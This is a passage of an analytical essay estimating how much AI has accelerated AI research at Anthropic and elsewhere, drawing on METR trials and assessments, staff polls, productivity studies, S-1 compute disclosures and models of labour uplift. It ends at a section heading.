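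Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers, most clearly when the result of each experiment determines the design of the next. In a project of ten such experiments, someone who works ten times as fast finishes the thinking in a tenth of the time. Ten people at normal speed can't match that, because they can't design the tenth experiment until they have seen the result of the ninth. They could start ten projects instead, but the best idea would probably have been in the first project, and they would need to keep each other informed.

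Forecasters model the loss by raising the number of workers to a power. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a power of roughly 0.7 for a company growing from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. At 0.7, having ten times the staff is worth as much as making the same staff five times as fast, and at 0.3 only twice as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, software progress would then be about 2.4 or 1.5 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times if the staff really worked ten times as fast. Both powers are assumptions, which Greenblatt and Lifland chose to be cautious about very large workforces.

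The post uses a thought experiment about three companies to support its view of how much research would speed up. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company working for a year. SlowCorp has the same total compute, but only a week, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp in the other direction, with 50 times as much working time, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers. He argues that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should expect AutomatedCorp to have a large advantage. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

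Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that the comparison is not quite symmetrical. People need time to get started on a problem, so cutting a year to a week may hurt them more than stretching a year to 50 would help. In the comparison, *all* of the faster company's work speeds up. An automated coder speeds up only the programming, so it falls far short of AutomatedCorp.

Confusing the two kinds of uplift can change a forecast considerably. If "AI makes our staff four times as productive" means a serial uplift, AI progress is 1.75 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights. If it means that AI is worth having four times as many staff, progress is about 1.5 times as fast with a power of 0.7 and 1.2 times as fast with a power of 0.3.

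A person answering a survey could easily report instead how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Greenblatt thinks this figure might be anywhere from 3 to 20 times for engineers at companies where he put the serial speed-up at 1.6 times. It is larger than the serial speed-up because people would have done different work without AI. They have moved towards tasks that AI is good at, including many they would never have done by hand.

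### Code that never ships

Data on developers outside the AI companies provide a check on this reasoning. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and followed the pair for up to 30 weeks.

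The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone until a task is finished. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), which is the study's headline 180 percent rise in coding activity. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that users install.

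Developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have done so just as they were starting a busy period. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two coding tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23 percent, far less than the AI agents did. Verbose AI code inflates the count of lines, but this can't explain the whole pattern, because the gains also shrink between commits and releases.

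Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort at the next. At that value, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by only about 60 percent. They warn that their production model is highly stylised, and they fitted it only to autocomplete. The newer agents do better than the model predicts at the middle stages, probably because they take over some of the work there too.

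An elasticity of 0.25 fits badly with Kwa's minimum of 0.5. In his model it would mean that Anthropic's engineers write code about 270 times as fast per hour and spend less than 2 percent of their time on it. One possible explanation is that much of Anthropic's extra code is of little use, as Rush suspects. App stores offer some support for this. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the total number of user ratings that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not grow. (Users may also simply not have found the new apps.)

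The other explanation is that research can skip much of the reviewing and polishing that delay a product release. Code for an experiment often has to work only once, for the person who wrote it. Greenblatt notes that unreliable and poorly understood code isn't catastrophic for much of AI research, and that most experiments are small, fairly self-contained projects. I expect AI research to gain more from AI-written code than the developers in the study did, but the study still gives good reason to doubt any forecast that measures output in lines of code.

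### Taste and waiting

Some of the human work that slows research is close to programming, and AI can take over part of it. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its engineers were merging much more code. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

Research taste is harder to automate than programming. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose between them. Automated programming makes these choices more frequent without making them easier, but AI is getting better at them.

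Anthropic argues that progress could speed up a lot even if AI never developed good research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this work, but it requires running experiments, which take time no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

Suppose a researcher spends a day writing code for an experiment, waits four days while a model trains, and spends a day studying the result. If AI writes the code instantly, the cycle takes five days instead of six, so it is 1.2 times as fast. The researcher can start other experiments during the wait, but each one needs chips. If the company's chips are already busy, the new experiments have to wait too. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers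 without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

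## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Estimates based on lines of code depend on guesses about what the code is worth. Timing people on the same kind of work with and without AI is more direct, and METR has run two such trials. Neither took place at an AI company, so they measure AI's effect on programmers in general rather than on AI researchers.

### Trials with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). They had worked on their project for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet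 through the code editor Cursor.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Because the developers described each task before it was randomly assigned, AI couldn't inflate their measured productivity by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. But the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. The models are also long out of date, so the slowdown now matters mainly as history. The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

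METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new recruits 4 percent less, which makes them 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

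METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

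Time measurements also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR therefore considers its estimates probable lower bounds and very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. Trials like this get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful AI had made their work (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025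 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

AI increases the speed of work more than its value because people use it for tasks that would otherwise take too long to be worth doing. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

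Even answers about value are probably too high. The first trial showed how badly people can judge their own time, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of the work for only two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

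Anthropic's polls of its staff have produced much higher numbers. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 people on its research teams thought they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should remove some of the effect of tasks people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

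*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average answer was about 12 times for the company's most capable internal model. Staff gave these answers as emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

A rise from 4 to 12 would still mean that AI's help had tripled if people always exaggerated by the same factor, but the polls were about different models, and their questions were probably asked in different ways. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

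### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic also publishes data on Claude's work, which don't depend on how productive people feel. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, had risen by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 percent.

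Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test covers only the part of research in which someone has already chosen the goal and a computer can score every attempt, so the result doesn't mean that research as a whole is 52 times as fast.

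Research taste is harder to score. In work sessions from early 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

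Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. The judge, a model from the same family, may also be biased toward Claude's answers. The improvement between models is more informative, although with 129 moments, chance alone could shift either percentage by about eight points.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, but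 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. The agents could find good experiments when they had a reliable measure of their progress, but choosing a problem worth solving takes a different kind of judgement.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a broader measure in September. If "leading" meant doing the work without people, and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, Amdahl's law would give a labour uplift of only 1.35 times. That is so far below the 12 times in the staff polls that the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. AI also speeds up work that people lead, and people probably still spend time on work that Claude leads. It is more useful to compare the 26 percent with Claude's share of the code. Claude writes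 most of the code Anthropic merges but leads only about a quarter of the research, as one would expect if AI is better at coding than at deciding what to do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this evidence measures whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR tried to find out in the assessment it published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not try the unreleased models itself.

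Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence comes from an index of AI capabilities. Individual benchmarks can't track progress well over several years, because scores stop rising once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

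The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how the index treats task difficulty. When METR varied such choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the measured acceleration isn't real. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

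### A jump or a faster trend?

Another possibility is that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Mythos Preview, the first of a family of models larger than Claude Opus, appeared two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the improvement between them at more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate. If we look only at released models, that single jump could explain most of the acceleration.

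METR could also use the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, it dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change in the trend looks more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they rule out a single jump (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

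But the data may fit a mixture of a one-off jump and a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. On this reading, progress has still accelerated, but extrapolating a trend 1.9 times as steep would treat part of a one-off gain as a permanent speedup.

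METR's estimate is also higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its estimate upward. Anthropic had published estimates closer to METR's, of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times with a later Haiku model.

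### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

The trend could have sped up for reasons other than AI, since Anthropic was also hiring and buying chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, a subjective judgement it called substantially uncertain.

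AI could have had this effect by making experiments quicker to code. In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli argues that much of it came from extra compute for experiments.

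METR found that AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check the 80 percent figure, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR based its conclusion that progress had doubled on the redacted evidence as well as the index scores.

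Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. In a post that Brinsa quotes, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was "hard to say exactly".

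METR kept sole control of its conclusions and took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

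METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence makes the case for a doubling stronger than the public data alone does, but how much stronger depends on how far one trusts METR's judgement.

### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the company's researchers far more than twice as productive. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her argument goes backwards through the formulas for AI progress:

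1. Overall progress is twice as fast.
2. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software efficiency must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast.
3. Labour and experiment compute matter equally for software progress. With no extra compute, the labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of labour. After several months of this, the uplift may have to be about 10.

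Cotra means a serial uplift, as if researchers had ten days for every day that passed outside the company. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12x from the Slack polls.

The result depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The table applies METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the increase. It converts overall progress into labour uplift under two sets of assumptions, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. In Greenblatt's version, software accounts for two thirds of overall progress and labour has an exponent of 0.55. In the "equal" version, software accounts for half and the exponent is 0.5.

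| Overall progress, compared with before | Speed with AI's contribution alone | Labour uplift, Greenblatt's weights | Labour uplift, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 9.3 | 18 |

METR would not have been surprised by any rate in the first column. The highest rate implies a labour uplift at least five times that implied by the lowest, because each conversion magnifies the differences between rates. So the assessment can support a claim that labour uplift is large, but it is too imprecise to show whether it is 3 or 10.

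The first step also assumes that a given rise in index scores still reflects the same gain in effective compute. Most of the benchmark tasks are well specified and have answers that a computer can check. If Anthropic has become better at training for such tasks in particular, scores could rise twice as fast while broader ability rose more slowly. METR is uncertain how its result relates to performance on real work.

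Cotra's third step uses the Cobb-Douglas formula. If labour can't replace compute as easily as that formula assumes, the required uplift is higher. For example, under equal weights, AI's contribution to a doubling of progress is a software speed-up of 2.6 times, which requires an uplift of 6.8 under Cobb-Douglas. The required uplift rises to about 8.5 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute is 0.83, and to 17 if it is 0.67. At 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because extra labour could at most double the speed of software progress. A strict shortage of experiment compute would therefore count against the claim that AI labour caused most of the acceleration.

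Cotra gives no formula for the last step, but a simple example shows how much it could matter. Suppose a company normally has to double its research inputs every year to keep software progress steady. At 2.6 times the old pace, it makes 1.3 years' worth of progress in six months, which is 0.8 years more than usual. Its normal growth in inputs doesn't cover the extra difficulty, so it needs 1.74 times the inputs (2^0.8) to keep up the pace. If it can add only labour, it needs three times as much, which raises the uplift from 6.8 to about 20. After three months at the faster pace, the uplift would be about 12.

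Cotra's 10 therefore fits best if the fast period has been short, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than in the example. METR thinks AI became the main cause of the faster progress only after late 2025, which is some reason to think the AI-driven period has been short, though faster progress uses up ideas whatever its cause.

Estimates based on researchers' work tend to be lower. Kwa put the uplift from AI coding at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. With Greenblatt's weights, that makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Internal models have improved since then, but the index measures the trend since October 2025, when AI was helping less. If Kwa is about right, AI coding alone can't explain a doubling throughout that year. Either progress was faster in the later months, other causes accounted for much of the speedup in the earlier ones, or AI was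 already helping a lot with tasks other than coding.

An uplift of 10 would require AI to have sped up much of the planning, reading and interpretation as well as the coding, unless writing more code is an unusually good substitute for thinking.

The agreement with the Slack polls is weaker evidence than it looks. In METR's survey, the median answer about speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the answers about value. If Anthropic's employees were thinking about speed and the same ratio applied to them, their figure of 12 would mean a gain in value of about 6 to 8, which is close to the table's 4.2 and 6.8 for a doubling of progress. The uplift therefore seems more likely to be somewhat below 10 than above it, unless good ideas are running out as quickly as in the example.

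### Did Anthropic reach its threshold?

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The version that METR read in private was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under 2 times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

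METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main measures put the speed-up at 1.97, so METR thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but the two numbers fall on different sides of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had raised a related objection in its review of the February report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

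In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argued on November 6 that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

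METR's estimate doesn't quite match the policy's test. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's threshold is double the *fastest* rate Anthropic had sustained before AI helped much. If progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the rate could have doubled since then without reaching the threshold. The policy also covers capabilities as a whole, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

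These gaps matter less for Anthropic's own statement, because the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. Cotra's reading is easier to defend on the question of cause, because the policy requires only plausibility there. METR's 80 percent estimate is enough to meet that standard, even if the true share is much lower.

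## How do AI companies divide their compute today?

Companies seldom publish how they divide their compute, but Anthropic had to disclose part of its division to sell shares to the public, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that spending went to research and development, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Compute for research and development therefore cost more than $4.4 billion, and compute for serving customers cost less than $3 billion.

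For 2025, Epoch AI has compared Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Company and period | Development compute | Serving compute | Development share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
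| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' development shares are larger partly because they sold so little. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million against expenses of $312 million, so it had few customers to serve. It also lets anyone download some of its models, and the cost of running those models on other people's chips doesn't appear in Z.ai's accounts.

Anthropic's 2025 figures are less reliable than the others because they come from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative. If they are about right, serving fell from 40 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026, even though revenue in those six months was 3.6 times that of all of 2025. Serving compute would have cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and at most 18 cents in early 2026. Some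 of that drop could come from differences in accounting.

The Chinese accounts also allow a rough estimate of the capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes to compute. If all their staff worked on research, the share was about 75 percent at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. Because these shares were already so high in 2025, a later rise would be better evidence about automation than a high share alone.

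Google and Meta are harder to study because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's computing power at around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). The range is wide mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

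### How fast the budgets are growing

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI can expand faster than the world's supply of chips because it still uses little of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates its share at about 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025.

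Anthropic's compute bill has recently grown even faster than fourfold a year. It tripled in six months, from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. But part of the latest rise reflects higher prices. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

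Staff costs have become small compared with compute costs. Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on staff in the third quarter, up from three times as much in the second. Its third-quarter staff costs were $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay.

Spending also only roughly indicates what the chips can do, because newer chips improve more at some jobs than at others. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw arithmetic capacity of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. If a company kept spending the same share of its budget on running AI workers, the amount of work they do could therefore grow much faster than the amount of training the company can do.

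### Final runs and experiments

The figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai separate development from serving but don't break development compute down further. The estimate that final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 provides such a breakdown, but it is two years old and covers only one company. The share could easily be higher in a year when a company trains a much larger model than before. If the same split had applied to Anthropic in 2025, about $410 million of its $4.1 billion in development compute would have gone to final runs.

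Testing ideas at several scales can easily use so much compute that the runs that produce the actual product get only a tenth of the total. Suppose a company does 3,000 small training runs, each with a thousandth of the compute of the final run. It repeats the most promising tests in 300 runs at a hundredth of the final run's compute, and then in 30 runs at a tenth. Each round uses three times as much compute as the final run. Together they use nine times as much, so the final run is a tenth of the total. The number of ideas tested would be at most half the number of runs, because each test compares two models.

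The share of a calendar year's development compute that goes to a final run also depends partly on when the run takes place. A final run lasts only part of the year, and the company's chips are busy with other work the rest of the time. If the stock of chips stays constant, a run that occupies half of the development chips for three months uses an eighth of the year's development compute. If the stock grows fourfold over the year, the same run uses about 7 percent in the first quarter or about 20 percent in the last. Two companies with identical research habits could therefore report quite different figures.

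Whether a run counts as a final run or an experiment also depends partly on its outcome. If a company starts a large run intending to release the model but abandons it because the results are poor, the compute counts as experiment compute. Some development compute fits neither category well. For example, a company may run an existing model to generate training data, and it could count that compute as part of the final run, as research or as a separate item.

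The final run depends on the recipe that experiments produce, so even a company that uses a small share of its compute for final runs can't necessarily enlarge them by taking compute from experiments without making the recipe worse.

### How much compute goes to AI-led research?

Anthropic published a more detailed snapshot in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. For compute, Anthropic examined the week of July 13 to 20.

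News reports disagree about what one of Anthropic's main figures measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12 percent. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, also reports the 6 percent figure, but says that safety work took about 12 percent of the compute within AI-driven research.

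The Chinese account is probably right, because it describes both numbers as measures of safety work and gives Anthropic's qualifications in more detail. Anthropic calls the safety shares conservative because it didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute it uses for safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. It also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the shares don't measure its overall safety effort.

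If the Chinese account is right, the snapshot gives no direct figure for AI-driven research, but the two percentages do set a limit. Call the share of development compute that goes to AI-driven research x. Safety work within AI-driven research then takes 0.12x of development compute, which can't be more than the 0.06 that all safety work takes:

0.12x ≤ 0.06, so x ≤ 0.5

AI-driven research could thus have taken at most about half of development compute that week, or slightly more if the ratio was rounded down. It would have reached half only if AI-driven projects included all of Anthropic's safety work. The share could also have been 12 percent, as EconoTimes reports, or much less, but the 12 percent figure relies on the less likely reading.

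In both accounts, "AI-driven" compute could mean the cost of running the AI, the cost of the experiments it leads, or both. Suppose an AI agent uses $100 of compute to write code and analyse results, and also starts a $10,000 training experiment. Counting only AI-worker compute gives $100, while counting everything the agent directs gives $10,100. If a company handed all its experiments over to AI, the second figure could rise sharply while the first stayed small.

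OpenAI's figures suggest that AI workers may still have used only a small share of its compute in August 2026. The median researcher then used a little over $600 worth of coding agents a day. For a thousand researchers, that would be about $220 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute. The true figure could be higher, because the heaviest users pull the average above the median, or lower, because $600 is what outside customers would pay and probably exceeds OpenAI's own costs. But according to Epoch AI, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, and six more doublings would bring the total for the same thousand researchers to $14 billion a year. Growth that fast is unlikely to last long, but even a few more months of it would make AI workers a substantial part of the compute budget.

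A single week can also be unrepresentative. If safety work normally used 10 percent of development compute, and a large final run then took 40 percent of the chips from every other project, the safety share would drop to 6 percent without any change in the company's priorities. A measurement from July may also be out of date already, because Anthropic's research was changing quickly. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26 percent in August.

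### How companies decide

A company gets the most from its chips by moving them between uses until one more chip would be worth the same in each. This is hard to apply because serving models to customers brings in money immediately, while the benefit of an experiment comes months later, if at all.

A high average return on serving compute isn't enough to show that a company should move chips from development to serving. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $5.50 for every dollar of serving compute. But more serving chips bring in more revenue only if customers are waiting to use them, and a company that cuts development may lose customers next year if a competitor has a better model.

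Contracts limit how much compute a company has to divide. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $542 billion, and perhaps $567 billion, of compute and infrastructure in the coming years, and warns that these costs could exceed what the company can pay. Revenue from serving models has to help cover them. Anthropic tells investors that it wants to increase its revenue per dollar of compute, which was a little over $2 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. It could raise this ratio quickly by buying less compute for development, but its later models would be worse.

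Within those limits, Anthropic uses its own software to choose which jobs run on which chips. It rents several kinds, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and says the software took years of investment to build. Anthropic was willing to pay a premium for large short-term purchases of compute in the third quarter, which suggests that it was short of compute but doesn't show whether the shortage affected customers or researchers. The details of research bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might have helped to answer this.

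Companies could also divide compute by fixed rules. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, as possible ways to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to change if companies coordinated to slow down. An outside inspector enforcing a limit on AI agents would need to know whether it covered the experiments they lead or only the compute used to run the agents themselves. The inspector would also have to check often, because OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August showed that a company can reassign much of its research compute within a week.

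## Would automation move compute from final training to experiments?

Even if a company can reassign its research chips within a week, it has to decide where they are most useful. Automation makes experiments more valuable because AI supplies more ideas and writes the code to test them. But running the AI workers also takes chips, and a better training recipe is useful only once the company trains a model with it.

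### A small model of the choice

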